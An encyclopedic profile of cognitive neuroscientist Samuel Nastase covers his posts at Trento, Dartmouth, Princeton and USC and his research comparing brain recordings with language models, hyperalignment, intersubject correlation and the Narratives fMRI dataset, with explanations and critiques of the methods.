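# Samuel A. Nastase: career and research at Dartmouth, Princeton and USC

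## Who is Samuel Nastase, and where has he worked?

Samuel A. Nastase is a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles, where he is an assistant professor of psychology and directs the Shared Minds Lab. He studies what different people's brains have in common when they watch a film, follow a story or talk to each other, and how one person conveys a thought to another. Much of this work uses language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, usually by predicting the next word. Nastase measures how well the numbers inside such a model match recordings from human brains.

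Nastase joined USC in the fall of 2025. Jensen (2025), in *New faculty strengthen USC Dornsife's social and natural sciences departments*, introduced him that September as one of twelve new faculty members. (Dornsife is the university's college of letters, arts and sciences.) He was at Princeton from 2018 to 2025, according to his profile on the college's site, USC Dornsife's *Samuel Nastase*. Several of his older web pages still place him at Princeton, so the profile is the better guide to his present job.

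Nastase may also be co-director of USC's Center for Computational Language Sciences, a group of linguists, psychologists, computer scientists and others who study language with computational methods. Shared Minds Lab's *People* page gave him that title in June 2026. But in February 2026 USC Dornsife listed only Morteza Dehghani, a professor of psychology and computer science, as the center's director, and did not list Nastase among the center's people. The center rarely updates its site, and its page on Dehghani, USC Dornsife's *Faculty* (2024), has not changed since August 2024. Nastase may well have taken on the role since, but for now his lab is the only source for the title.

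### Education and posts

Nastase studied cognitive science and philosophy at Johns Hopkins University and graduated in May 2010. His *CV* lists Michael McCloskey as his adviser. He then moved to Italy for a master's degree in cognitive neuroscience at the University of Trento, which he finished in July 2012 under Uri Hasson.

The Trento papers are about uncertainty, whereas he now works with stories and conversations. A 2014 paper on series of sights and sounds distinguished brain systems that track uncertainty in either sense from systems specific to one sense. A 2015 paper used the connections between brain regions to separate the entropy of what people hear (roughly, how unpredictable a sequence is) from its complexity. He kept publishing with the Trento group until 2018, well after he had left.

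Nastase received his doctorate in December 2017 from Dartmouth College, where he worked with James Haxby on how the brain represents the meaning of what people see. In the summer of 2016, he spent three months as a student intern at Siemens Healthcare, where Francisco Pereira was his adviser.

He was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton from 2018 to 2022, advised by Uri Hasson and Kenneth Norman. He became a lecturer there in 2021 and an associate research scholar in 2023. Most of his best-known work comes from these years, including a large public collection of brain recordings from people listening to stories and his first comparisons of language models with the brain, a line of research others had already begun. He also did some work on attention and awareness with Michael Graziano, another Princeton neuroscientist.

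In December 2024 he gave an invited talk, "Learning a shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts to others", to USC's psychology department. He gave talks under that title eleven times between October 2022 and February 2025, including in Indiana, in Shanghai and back at Trento. The title is a fair summary of what he was working on when USC hired him.

### Two researchers named Uri Hasson

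Nastase has worked with two different cognitive neuroscientists named Uri Hasson, one at Trento and one at Princeton. Readers of his CV could easily mistake them for the same person.

The Uri Hasson at Princeton studied at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and received his doctorate in neurobiology from the Weizmann Institute of Science in 2004. His *Curriculum Vitae* then lists four years at New York University and, from 2008, Princeton, but no post at Trento. According to Neurotree, an online family tree of scientists and their advisers, the Uri Hasson at Trento trained as a psychologist at Princeton under Philip Johnson-Laird and Sam Glucksberg, then did postdoctoral work in Chicago. His entry, *Uri Hasson*, also lists Nastase as his student from 2010 to 2012. The publication records support this, since the University of Trento's *Hasson, Uri* record includes both the 2015 paper on entropy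 and the 2018 paper, and the Princeton Hasson's list includes neither.

The two Hassons are easy to confuse. Both finished their doctorates in 2004, and the Trento Hasson earned his at Princeton, where the other now teaches. The Neurotree entry seems to be wrong about one student, Lauren Silbert. It lists her under the Trento Hasson, but Hasson Lab's *People* page lists her as a former graduate student of the Princeton lab. The two men's interests have also become more similar. The Trento Hasson, who works at CIMeC, the university's center for mind and brain sciences, now studies how knowledge in neural networks relates to knowledge in people. From here on, "Hasson" means the Princeton one.

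### Main collaborators

James Haxby, a professor at Dartmouth, studies vision, particularly how patterns of activity across many points of the cortex carry information about what a person is looking at. He also developed hyperalignment, a method that maps different people's response patterns into a common space. Nastase has continued to publish with him since finishing his doctorate.

Uri Hasson is a professor in Princeton's psychology department and its neuroscience institute. He decided early on that tightly controlled experiments left out the complexity that brains evolved to handle, so he had people watch films and listen to stories in the scanner instead. To analyze the results, he and his colleagues developed intersubject correlation, which measures how closely different people's brain activity rises and falls together during the same film or story. More recently, according to Hasson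 Lab, he has turned to infants, with a project that recorded over a million hours of life in young children's homes.

Kenneth Norman, also a Princeton professor, studies memory, partly by building computer models of how people store and retrieve experiences. He chaired the psychology department in 2018, the year Nastase arrived. Princeton Alumni Weekly interviewed him that year as a collaborator of Hasson's.

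Ariel Goldstein, now at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is the first author of several of the papers comparing language models with the brain, including the 2022 *Nature Neuroscience* paper that made this line of work widely known. In 2020, he also wrote two essays with Nastase and Hasson on how neuroscientists should run experiments and what they can learn from neural networks.

The lab counts Zaid Zada among Nastase's past mentees. He led a study of brain activity in pairs of people talking, published in the journal *Neuron* in 2024. Hasson and Nastase were its senior authors. Zada is now a postdoctoral researcher in Alexander Huth's lab at the University of California, Berkeley.

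### How the research works

Most of the recordings in this research come from two techniques. One is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. It covers the whole brain and needs no surgery, so healthy volunteers can take part. But the blood takes several seconds to respond, and a speaker says about a dozen words in that time, so the effects of those words overlap in the signal.

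Electrocorticography (ECoG) is much faster. It uses electrodes on the surface of the brain itself and picks up electrical activity within milliseconds, which is quick enough to follow speech word by word. Nobody has this operation for the sake of an experiment. The participants are epilepsy patients whose surgeons have put the electrodes in to find where seizures start, so there are few of them, and the position of the electrodes depends on what each patient needs. (The USC Dornsife (2025) news story about his arrival has a slip here: it expands the abbreviation as "Electrocochleography", which is a test of the inner ear.)

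Nastase mostly uses these techniques for naturalistic neuroimaging, which means recording brain activity while people do something close to everyday life, such as watching a film or having a conversation. In a traditional experiment, a researcher shows people isolated words or pictures, changes one thing at a time and looks for a difference in the brain. This makes the cause of an effect fairly clear but leaves open whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. In a story, sound, grammar, meaning and plot all change together, so the researcher has to separate their effects afterwards.

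According to its *Research* summary, the Shared Minds Lab records brain activity in a natural setting, writes each hypothesis down as a computational model, and tests the model against the recordings. For language, the hypothesis is usually a contextual embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word in its context. Older methods gave the word "cold" one fixed list, but a language model produces different lists for "cold" after "she caught a" and after "the soup had gone", because the list depends on the words that came before. A researcher can therefore give every word of an hour-long story its own numerical description without deciding in advance which features of meaning matter.

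The next step is to test whether those numbers predict brain activity, using a procedure called an encoding model. Suppose *x* is the embedding of a word and *y* is the activity at one electrode shortly after the word begins. A regression finds the weights *w* that bring the weighted sum *w · x* as close as possible to *y* over one part of the recording. The researcher then uses the same weights to predict activity in a part not used for the fitting, and correlates the prediction with the activity the electrode recorded there. A correlation near zero means that the embeddings did not help predict the activity. A good score shows that the embeddings contain information that varies with the brain's activity. It is much harder to say whether it also shows that the brain and the model work in a similar way.

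Neuroscientists call this kind of match "alignment", meaning a measured correspondence between two brains or between a brain and a model. In AI safety, the word means getting AI systems to do what people intend, but the correspondence measured here isn't evidence about a model's values. The title of a 2025 paper by Nastase and his colleagues, "Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment to large language models", refers first to alignment among the patients and then to alignment between the patients and the model. The term was still in use in 2026, in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* Shared Minds Lab also uses it more loosely on its home page, for people coming to understand each other ("how we become aligned").

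### Teaching and research at USC

In his first year at USC, Nastase taught the honors seminar for neuroscience undergraduates and the accompanying honors thesis course in fall and spring. In spring 2026 he also taught his own graduate course. Nastase (2026) describes it in *Computational Language Neuroscience* as covering the computational parallels between language models and the human brain, for doctoral students in psychology, neuroscience, linguistics or computer science.

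The readings begin with the neurobiology of language, from a 1970 paper by Geschwind to a 2024 one by Fedorenko and colleagues. The early weeks also cover a debate that long predates large language models, about whether the mind handles language by applying rules to symbols or by learning statistical patterns from experience, and whether networks of simple connected units, an approach known as connectionism, could do it without explicit rules. Large language models come in later as the current form of that debate. Students present most of the readings and learn the methods through programming exercises. In the second half, they work in groups on a new, small-scale study of the kind Nastase does, combining a language model with publicly available brain recordings.

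The lab is new and small. Nastase (2025) announced on Bluesky on October 1, 2025 that he was recruiting doctoral students to start in fall 2026. By June 2026 he had a postdoctoral researcher, Sajjad Torabian, a doctoral student, April Luo, and an undergraduate assistant. Torabian, who ran controlled fMRI experiments on social perception for his doctorate, now studies how the brain turns what people see during a social encounter into structured context. Luo works on computational psychiatry and uses language models to analyze brain signals from natural conversation. She is also interested in brain–computer interfaces for speech.

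Language is the largest part of the lab's program, but Nastase also wants to know how people coordinate their actions, an interest that dates from his years at Dartmouth. Shared Minds Lab describes the back-and-forth of social life as "notoriously absent or underdeveloped" in computational models of vision and language. One remedy it proposes is to simulate groups of artificial agents and study how they learn to cooperate. In February 2024, while still at Princeton, Nastase gave a talk at a Google DeepMind workshop in London about coupling between artificial "brains" that learn to play a game together.

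## What did he work on in James Haxby's group at Dartmouth?

In his doctoral work, Nastase asked whether the brain represents the same sight differently depending on what a person is looking for. He built on an idea Haxby had argued for since a 2001 *Science* paper on faces and objects, that information about what a person sees lies in patterns across many brain locations.

### Patterns and distances

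An fMRI scanner measures activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels, which were 3 mm on a side in Nastase's Dartmouth studies. Suppose a clip of a running horse produces activity of 3 in one voxel and 1 in its neighbor, and a clip of an eating horse produces 1 and 3. A researcher who averages the two voxels will get 2 for both clips and find no difference, even though the two patterns are easy to tell apart.

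Each pattern is a point in a space with one axis per voxel. The two points here are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the distance between them is √((3 − 1)² + (1 − 3)²), or about 2.8. The arithmetic is the same with a hundred voxels. Many studies use one minus the correlation between two patterns instead of the straight-line distance. A researcher computes the distance between the patterns for every pair of stimuli and puts the results in a table. These distances make up the region's representational geometry.

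Because the table contains only the distances between stimuli, a researcher can compare one person's table with another's, or with one derived from a hypothesis, without first matching up brain locations.

### The 2017 attention study

In *Attention selectively reshapes the geometry of distributed semantic representation* (*Cerebral Cortex*, 2017), Nastase, Connolly and colleagues asked whether this geometry stays fixed or shifts with a person's goals. Nastase, Halchenko and colleagues released the scans for others to use and described the design in detail in *Neural Responses to Naturalistic Clips of Behaving Animals* (2018).

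Twelve adults from the Dartmouth community watched silent two-second clips of animals in the wild. The clips showed primates, ungulates (hoofed mammals), birds, reptiles or insects eating, fighting, running or swimming. Each of the 20 combinations of animal and behavior had two clips and their mirror images, for a total of 80 clips. Participants saw every clip once in each of ten runs, which lasted six and a half minutes each.

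Before each run, the participants read whether to attend to behavior or taxonomy. In a behavior run, they pressed a button when two clips in a row showed the same behavior, and in a taxonomy run, when two in a row showed the same kind of animal. They ignored repetitions of the other kind. They were 99% accurate on both tasks. Both tasks used the same clips, so the clips can't explain a difference in brain activity between the tasks.

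The researchers then compared the measured geometry with two simple models. The 20 combinations make 190 pairs. A behavior model predicts short distances for the 40 pairs that share a behavior, and a taxonomy model predicts them for the 30 pairs that share a kind of animal. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each model contributes to the measured distances, and repeated this for one small patch of cortex after another, a procedure called searchlight analysis.

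Attention changed the geometry in both tasks. When people attended to behavior, the patterns for different behaviors became easier to tell apart in three areas:

- anterior intraparietal cortex, toward the top of the brain, which many researchers link to the goals of actions
- pericentral cortex, around the groove that separates the main movement and touch areas
- ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, best known for recognizing objects and faces

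When participants attended to taxonomy, response patterns in ventral temporal cortex for different kinds of animals became easier to tell apart. In the paper's interpretation, attention makes response patterns more distinct along whichever dimension matters for the task, which makes the relevant information easier for other brain areas to use.

I think the result is plausible, but the design can't fully support the word "enhanced".

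The study had no neutral task for comparison, as Nastase and colleagues acknowledge in the data paper, so attention may have increased the relevant differences, reduced the irrelevant ones, or both. Participants could also move their eyes freely, and someone judging species may look at a different part of the clip from someone judging behavior. The sample was also small, with twelve participants.

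In the data paper, the researchers also checked whether the patterns distinguished the categories. They trained a classifier to recognize behaviors using four kinds of animals, then tested it on the fifth. Its best accuracy anywhere in cortex was 56%, compared with 25% for guessing. The equivalent test for kinds of animals reached 36%, compared with 20% for guessing. Each figure comes from only one of the two tasks, so neither measures the effect of attention.

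Other researchers have since found something similar with longer films. In one such study, which Nastase reviewed publicly in *Open reviews* (2021), Shahdloo and colleagues had people search a film for either locomotion or communication, and the responses of individual voxels shifted toward the category they were looking for.

### Hyperalignment

Comparing distances avoids the problem that no two brains are laid out in quite the same way. The problem remains for encoding models, because they predict activity at particular locations. To fit a model to one person and test it on another, a researcher has to match locations between the two brains. Anatomy matches them only roughly, whereas hyperalignment matches them by how they respond.

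Let *A* and *B* be two people's responses to the same film, with a row for each moment and a column for each location. The method looks for the rotation *R* that makes *AR* as close as possible to *B*, which means minimizing the sum of squared differences, ‖*AR* − *B*‖². (Strictly, *R* can also include a reflection.) Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

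1. Multiply the transpose of *A* by *B* to get *M* = *A*ᵀ*B*, which records how strongly each location in the first brain goes with each location in the second.
2. Split *M* by singular value decomposition into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are rotations (or reflections) and Σ only stretches or shrinks.
3. Drop the stretching and keep *R* = *UV*ᵀ.

This works because rotating *A* doesn't change its overall size. The squared difference between *AR* and *B* therefore depends on *R* only through their overlap, which *UV*ᵀ maximizes.

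In an example with two locations and two clips, the first person's responses, relative to each location's usual level, are (2, 0) to running and (0, 1) to eating. The second person's are (0, 2) and (−1, 0), which are the same patterns turned by 90 degrees. Compared location by location, the two people's responses have a total squared difference of 10. Here *M* has rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0). Its decomposition gives stretches of 4 and 1, and dropping them leaves an *R* with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying (2, 0) by *R* gives (0, 2), and multiplying (0, 1) by *R* gives (−1, 0), so the difference falls to zero. The distance between the two clips was √5 in both people before the rotation, so their geometry was the same and only its layout across the two locations differed.

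Aligning a whole group requires a common target. Cara Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues describe one version of the procedure in *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*. They start with one arbitrarily chosen person's data, rotate a second person's data to match, and average the two. They rotate the third person's data to that average, update it, and continue through the group. Then they align everyone again to the resulting template and recompute the average. They work in small overlapping patches of cortex so that a rotation can't mix locations from opposite ends of the brain. The transpose of a person's transformation reverses the mapping, carrying other people's data into that person's brain layout, as Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby explain in *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome*.

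Hyperalignment assumes that people's responses to the same film have roughly the same geometry. If two viewers understood a scene differently, a rotation can't remove that difference, because it preserves all distances within each person's data. The film also has to be varied enough to bring out the distinctions that matter later.

A rotation of 100 locations has 4,950 adjustable values, so it can overfit, aligning much of the noise along with the signal. Researchers therefore fit the rotations on one part of the data and test them on another. Van Uden and colleagues fit them on three runs of a film and tested them on the fourth, with each run taking a turn as the test run. *A cortical surface template for human neuroscience* describes a simpler split, with the first half of a film for fitting and the second for testing.

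Haxby's group published hyperalignment in 2011, before Nastase joined, and extended it to the whole cortex in 2016. Nastase mostly applied and explained the method. He helped combine it with encoding models in the Van Uden study and co-wrote a 2020 review of it in *eLife*. He and nine others also wrote *Hybrid hyperalignment* (Busch, Slipski and colleagues, 2021), which brings two kinds of information into one common space: how brain locations respond to a film, and how their activity correlates with that of other brain areas. He later applied the idea of a shared space to ECoG recordings at Princeton.

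### Observed actions

The attention study also found that the animals' behavior shaped the geometry far more than the kind of animal did, across much of the visual system and beyond it. This second result has occupied Nastase for longer than the first. It held even in ventral temporal cortex, where most researchers would have expected the animal's form to matter most. *Naturalistic stimuli reveal a dominant role for agentic action in visual representation* (Haxby, Gobbini and Nastase, 2020) reports that behavior accounted for 2.5 times as much variance there as taxonomy. Behavior dominated under both tasks, so attention alone doesn't explain the result.

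Haxby and his co-authors argue that researchers had missed this because they relied on still pictures, which contain little or no action. They point to older experiments in which ventral temporal cortex responded to actions even though the displays showed hardly any animal or human form. Some used points of light that moved like a walking body, and others used triangles that seemed to coax or chase each other. In several other studies, however, moving faces and bodies produced no stronger response there than photographs did. Haxby and his co-authors reply that the photographs were often frames from the same videos and already implied the action. That is a reasonable answer, though they agree that their own result needs support from other stimuli and methods.

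In the animal clips, running may look much the same whichever animal is doing it, so a region that seems to represent the meaning of "running" could be responding to the motion instead. *Action features dominate cortical representation during natural vision*, a February 2025 preprint by Jung, Han and colleagues with Nastase as last author, addresses this weakness directly.

Eighteen people watched 63 minutes of *Life*, a nature documentary narrated by David Attenborough, with no task except to keep still. The researchers labeled the film about every five seconds with words for the actions, the agents (the animals) and the scenes. They turned each word into a fixed list of numbers with GloVe, an older method. They then reduced the three sets to 40 dimensions each so that none had an advantage from its size, and added a fourth set that measured low-level visual motion. After hyperalignment,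 they fitted an encoding model to all four sets together and tested it on a part of the film and a participant left out of the fitting.

The researchers left out one set at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became, to find what each set contributed by itself. They then identified which set, or overlap between sets, explained the most at each of thousands of points on the cortical surface. Actions alone explained the most at 4,984 points, agents alone at 475 and scenes alone at 495. Motion alone explained the most at 5,586 points, mainly in early visual areas.

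Jung and colleagues found that where the four sets can be separated, actions predict activity over a much wider area than agents or scenes do, and low-level motion doesn't account for this. They conclude that the brain gives roughly ten times as much cortex to observed actions as to agents or scenes, which is more than their results support. In by far the largest group, 15,239 points, the overlap of all four sets explained the most, and counting the points where each set predicted best doesn't measure how much better it predicted. Agents also gave the best predictions of any set in the lateral occipital cortex, a well-known visual region. The scans overlap with data from the 2017 study, so the analysis is only partly an independent confirmation.

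In the newest study, *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision*, Han, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) scanned 23 new participants as they watched 90 short clips of people, instead of animals, performing everyday actions. Seventeen of them also arranged the clips on a screen, placing similar ones close together, once by social content and once by transitivity, meaning how far an action is directed at an object or goal. In three more rounds, they arranged still frames by the people, objects or scenes in them. The researchers used the distances on the screen to build models, which they compared with the geometry in the brain.

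The two action models together explained up to 22% of the variance in that geometry, compared with 12% for the three models of visual content and 7% for models based on word meanings. These figures are low partly because brain recordings are noisy. Han and colleagues used the agreement between participants to estimate how much variance any model could explain, and the action models explained almost 40% of that amount. In ventral temporal cortex, the action models also did better than the models of people, objects and scenes.

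There are two reasons for caution. Participants judged actions from moving clips and visual content from stills, so some of the gap may come from the difference between video and photographs, as the paper acknowledges. The scanner task may also have contributed, because participants occasionally had to choose which of two action words fitted the clip they had just seen. This gave them a reason to attend to actions, and Nastase's 2017 study found that attending to actions makes them stand out more in the brain. The documentary study had no such task, so the two studies together provide stronger evidence than either alone.

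### Open peer review

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist who helped develop the analysis of representational geometry, publishes his peer reviews online. His online review of one of Nastase's manuscripts led the Dartmouth group to start posting preprints, which are drafts that researchers make public before a journal accepts them. WIRED covered Kriegeskorte's campaign in 2017 under the headline "Rogue Neuroscientist on a Mission to Hack Peer Review". The Federation of European Neuroscience Societies (FENS) shared the article that March in *Open policy by EJN published in Wired* (2017), because the article also discussed the *European Journal of Neuroscience*'s decision to publish signed reviews with its papers.

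Nastase took up the practice himself. His *Open reviews* page begins in January 2017 and lists dozens of reviews, including two of preprints that Kriegeskorte co-wrote. When a journal asks him to review a paper that is already public as a preprint, he tries to post his review when he sends it to the journal, usually under his name. *Open reviews* (2025) includes his December 2025 review of a study that compared how well vision models and language models predicted brain activity in people watching the BBC series *Sherlock*. A vision model predicted it better, which Nastase found surprising.

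## What did he build and argue for in the study of natural stories and films?

At Princeton, Nastase worked mostly with stories, which are harder to analyze than two-second clips of animals. A researcher can label a clip "running" and look for a response to running, but a story's meaning builds up over minutes, and nobody knows in advance how activity in a given brain area should rise and fall as someone listens. Between 2019 and 2021, he explained a method that avoids this problem, assembled a large public dataset, and wrote two essays with his colleagues Goldstein and Hasson arguing that neuroscientists should work this way. Three of the five papers his lab now lists under *Selected publications* come from these years.

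### Intersubject correlation

Hasson and four colleagues introduced intersubject correlation in 2004, in a study of people watching a film. Nastase contributed a tutorial, *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (2019), written with Gazzola and other colleagues. It treats the signal from one place in a listener's brain as a mixture of three parts. The first is a response that the story produces in every listener at the same time. The second is specific to the individual listener, who may recall a memory of her own or understand a moment late. The third is unrelated to the story and comes from stray thoughts, breathing and head movement. Only the first part lines up from one person to the next, so correlating two people's signals over time picks it out.

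Suppose the shared response has a variance of 1, and everything individual, including noise, adds a variance of 3. Each person's signal then has a variance of 4. Two people have only the shared response in common, so their covariance is 1 and the expected correlation between them is 1/√(4 × 4), or 0.25. The pairwise form of the method calculates this correlation for every pair of people, which means 78 pairs in a group of thirteen.

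In the leave-one-out form, the researcher correlates each person with the average of everyone else. Averaging 12 people leaves the shared response unchanged but shrinks the individual variance from 3 to 3/12, or 0.25, because individual ups and downs tend to cancel. The average therefore has a variance of 1 + 0.25, or 1.25, and the expected correlation is 1/√(4 × 1.25), or about 0.45. As the group grows, the correlation approaches 0.5, the square root of the pairwise figure. Both calculations use the same brains, so a correlation of 0.45 in one paper and 0.25 in another may reflect equally similar responses.

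Each of the 13 people appears in 12 pairs, so the 78 correlations aren't independent, and an ordinary t-test would exaggerate how certain the result is. One alternative is to resample people instead of pairs. Another is to shift each recording by a random interval, many times, and see how high the correlation gets by chance.

Both forms of the method use the other listeners' brain activity to predict a region's response, without any description of the story. In a conventional fMRI analysis, the researcher has to predict when the region will respond and add an estimate of how slowly blood flow reacts. The other listeners' activity already includes that delay. The listeners share only the story from moment to moment, so a reliable correlation means that the region carries some information about it.

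The correlation doesn't show what that information is. A region's activity could track the plot or just the loudness of the speaker's voice. A value near zero is ambiguous too, because the region may not respond to the story or may respond differently in each person. This limits research on stories, since personal memories and interpretations are much of what a story brings to mind. The method also misses responses that come at different times in different people, and it can pick up effects of breathing if a tense scene makes everyone hold their breath at once. A high value doesn't mean that a region became more active, because shared drops count as much as shared rises.

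Researchers can learn more by changing one thing and checking which correlations between people remain. In one experiment that Nastase and colleagues describe, Russian speakers heard a story in Russian and English speakers heard it in translation. Brain areas whose activity still matched across the two groups must have followed something other than the sound of the words. In another, researchers compared a storyteller's brain activity with that of listeners, and the closeness of the match predicted how well each listener understood the story. A variant of the method correlates activity in one region of one person's brain with activity in a different region of someone else's, to find areas that work together during a story. Breathing and movement can make unrelated regions within one brain look connected, and comparing across people removes most of this effect.

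### The Narratives dataset

In *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*, Nastase, Liu and colleagues (2021) released 891 scans of 345 adults listening to 27 spoken stories. The stories last from about 3 to 56 minutes and total 4.6 hours, or about 43,000 words. Across all listeners, the scans cover 6.4 days of listening.

Hasson's and Norman's labs had collected the scans at Princeton between October 2011 and September 2018, mostly before Nastase arrived and for many different experiments. The paper has 25 authors. Several of the original studies had changed something about the story or the listener, and the public release keeps a record of who was in which group:

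| Story | Participants | What the original study varied |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretty Mouth and Green My Eyes" | 40 | Whether listeners first read that a character was having an affair or that his friend was paranoid |
| "Milky Way" | 53 | A few words per sentence, which in one version changed the plot |
| "It's Not the Fall That Gets You" | 56 | Whether the segments came in order or scrambled |
| "Shapes" | 59 | Whether the narrator described a cartoon as moving shapes or as a social drama |
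| "Merlin" and "Sherlock" | 36 | Which of the two television episodes listeners had already seen |

Nastase and his colleagues put all of this into one standard file format and ran the same software on every scan to correct for head movement and fit each brain to a common template. They also supplied the audio, along with transcripts that give the time of each word and speech sound. The software that timed the words failed to locate 1.8% of them. They checked the quality of the scans with intersubject correlation, since a listener whose auditory cortex activity matches nobody else's probably has bad data. The release is in the public domain, according to NITRC, a site for sharing neuroimaging tools and data.

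Outside Princeton, Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King used the collection to compare language models with the brain, and Nastase later did the same with some of the stories. He had also used story-listening data to work on aligning people who haven't heard the same story, a problem that hyperalignment leaves open. A 2020 paper listed on his CV does this using the connections between brain regions, which people share even when the stories differ.

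The dataset includes many people but averages fewer than three scans per participant, so it suits comparisons between people better than detailed models of any one brain. The participants were 22 years old on average, and many were Princeton students.

### "Keep it real"

In *Keep it real*, Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020) question an assumption behind most laboratory work on the mind, that the brain follows a few simple rules which researchers can isolate one at a time and later combine to explain ordinary behavior. In everyday life, many things change at once and affect each other, and evolution has shaped the brain to use those relationships. Someone who recognizes a friend across a street copes with distance, light, angle and expression together. An experiment that holds all but one of these constant removes the problem the brain has to solve. It may also create combinations that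 never occur outside the laboratory, so its result may hold only there.

Nastase and his co-authors take their remedy from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who complained in the 1940s that his colleagues sampled people carefully but picked their stimuli by hand. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations the way they sample people, keeping the variables related as they are in life. Nastase and his co-authors conclude that theories of the brain should come from natural settings, which they say researchers now use mostly to check theories from the laboratory.

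The essay's best evidence comes from vision. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described how cells in a cat's primary visual cortex respond to edges at different angles, and many researchers hoped to explain all of early vision in the same way. Later work found that cells in this region respond quite differently to natural images. In 2005, two vision scientists estimated that the field understood only 10 to 20% of how the region normally operates. The essay's other main example is machine learning, where engineers made rapid progress by training networks on huge, uncontrolled collections of images and text. These examples show that some laboratory findings carry over badly to natural conditions, but the essay gives no count of how many do.

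The most serious objection is that without control over the input, researchers can't tell what causes a response. Tibon and colleagues point out, in a general discussion of research designs, that tight control lets researchers track the specific mental processes a task sets off. In a story, the frightening passages may also be the loud ones, and a brain region that follows them could be responding to the fear or the volume. Encoding models don't automatically solve this problem. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) had already warned that these models' weights are hard to interpret when the predictors are correlated, as they nearly always are in natural material.

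Nastase and colleagues accept that naturalistic experiments resemble observational research, with entangled variables and few examples of anything rare, and they still want controlled experiments for testing hypotheses. They propose separating the variables afterwards with statistical models, as Nastase later did with the nature documentary. They add that anyone who separates the variables in advance has to show that the result still holds in real life.

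That answer works only to the extent that the variables sometimes vary independently in the recording. In the documentary study, the overlap among the features often explained the most, and no statistical method can divide that overlap among them. The "Pretty Mouth" experiment offers a better solution. Everyone heard the same natural story, but the researchers randomly assigned them one of two introductions to read first. In high-level brain areas, people who had read the same introduction matched each other more closely than they matched the other group, and the introduction is the only plausible cause. The essay recommends manipulations of this general kind, though it devotes much more space to the problems with control.

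### "Direct fit to nature"

The companion essay, *Direct Fit to Nature*, is about what the brain might be doing if it doesn't follow simple rules. In 2026, it had 282 citations in the Scopus database, compared with 219 for *Keep it real*.

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that a model with a great many adjustable parameters can predict well if its data cover enough of the world, although textbooks warn that such a model will fit the noise in its data and predict badly. They distinguish interpolation, predicting new cases that fall among those already seen, from extrapolation, predicting cases outside that range. A very large model with enough examples can interpolate well without the underlying rule that extrapolation requires.

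They demonstrated this with a small network of about 180,600 adjustable weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave with *x* between −5 and 5. Within that range, the network predicted new points as well as the formula for the wave, which has a single parameter. It failed completely when *x* was between −15 and −5 or between 5 and 15. They then kept the sine wave in the middle, replaced the rest of the curve with an arbitrary wandering line, and trained the same network on 30,000 points from the whole range. This time it predicted new points throughout, while the formula would have been useless outside the middle.

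They argue that the brain is in the same position as the network. A cubic millimeter of cortex has roughly 300 million adjustable connections, and a child hears several million words a year. Much of what people have to learn, such as what faces look like, may have no simple formula. A brain that fits its experience directly could recognize faces and follow speech without representing any rules for doing so. Besides size, this requires a world with some structure to find, a learner that samples it widely and pursues a useful goal, and something to limit overfitting. If pictures are labeled at random, there is no such structure, and a network can memorize thousands of them perfectly but learn nothing that helps with a new one.

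Hasson and his co-authors compare this process to evolution, which produced eyes and wings without a theory of optics or flight. Anyone who searched the first network for a sine wave would probably find something like one, but only because the researchers had put it in the data. Likewise, when experimenters find a simple variable in a brain scan, it may reflect the design of their experiment.

One objection is that people cope with new situations much better than networks do. Using recordings from monkeys, Spandan Madan and colleagues found that standard network-based models of the brain generalize poorly to conditions absent from their training, according to Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize*. Harel, Paugam and St-Laurent (2025) also report poor generalization in *Brittle Brain Encoding*. Researchers can easily miss this problem because test data often resemble the training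 data more than they realize. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) reports that methods for recreating the picture a person is looking at from fMRI did poorly on a second dataset, and that the test pictures in the first dataset fell into the same clusters as the training pictures.

Hasson and colleagues agree that direct fitting doesn't extrapolate, but they argue that a wide enough sample leaves little outside it. They also accept that people sometimes go beyond their experience, as when they discover a law of physics. They attribute this to slower, deliberate thought, which they believe grows out of direct fitting in some way they can't yet explain. In 2020 they wrote that mathematics and logic seemed out of reach for such models. Large networks now prove new theorems, which supports their hunch that fitting can go further than most psychologists expected, though those networks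 may still only be interpolating.

The amount of data is a harder problem. The essay uses GPT-2 as its example of a language model. OpenAI released it in 2019 and trained it on 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly seven billion words. A child who hears five million words a year would need more than a thousand years to hear that many. Hasson and his co-authors note that children also see, act and deal with other people, which gives them information that a text model lacks. This may be the right answer, but they don't estimate how much the extra information helps.

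Hasson and colleagues also respond to the objection that prediction isn't explanation. Critics say a network that recognizes faces without showing how is a black box, which leaves science with two mysteries instead of one. The sources the essay cites for this view include a 1991 paper by Michael McCloskey, Nastase's undergraduate adviser. Hasson and colleagues reply that artificial networks are "glass boxes", because their builders know the architecture, the learning rule, the goal, the training data and every weight. They think critics want a set of simple rules inside the network, and that there may be none to find.

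The reply is more convincing for artificial networks than for brains, because nobody can list the brain's learning rules and goals. Two networks of different design may also predict the same brain activity equally well, in which case researchers can't tell from prediction alone which one works more like the brain.

### Later statements on AI

When the second essay came out, Hasson and Nastase told Medical Xpress (2020) that they wanted to find out whether brains and artificial networks have "shared signals". That May, Nastase presented the direct-fit argument to a reading group at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. In August 2023, he spoke at a Hong Kong roundtable on ChatGPT and large language models.

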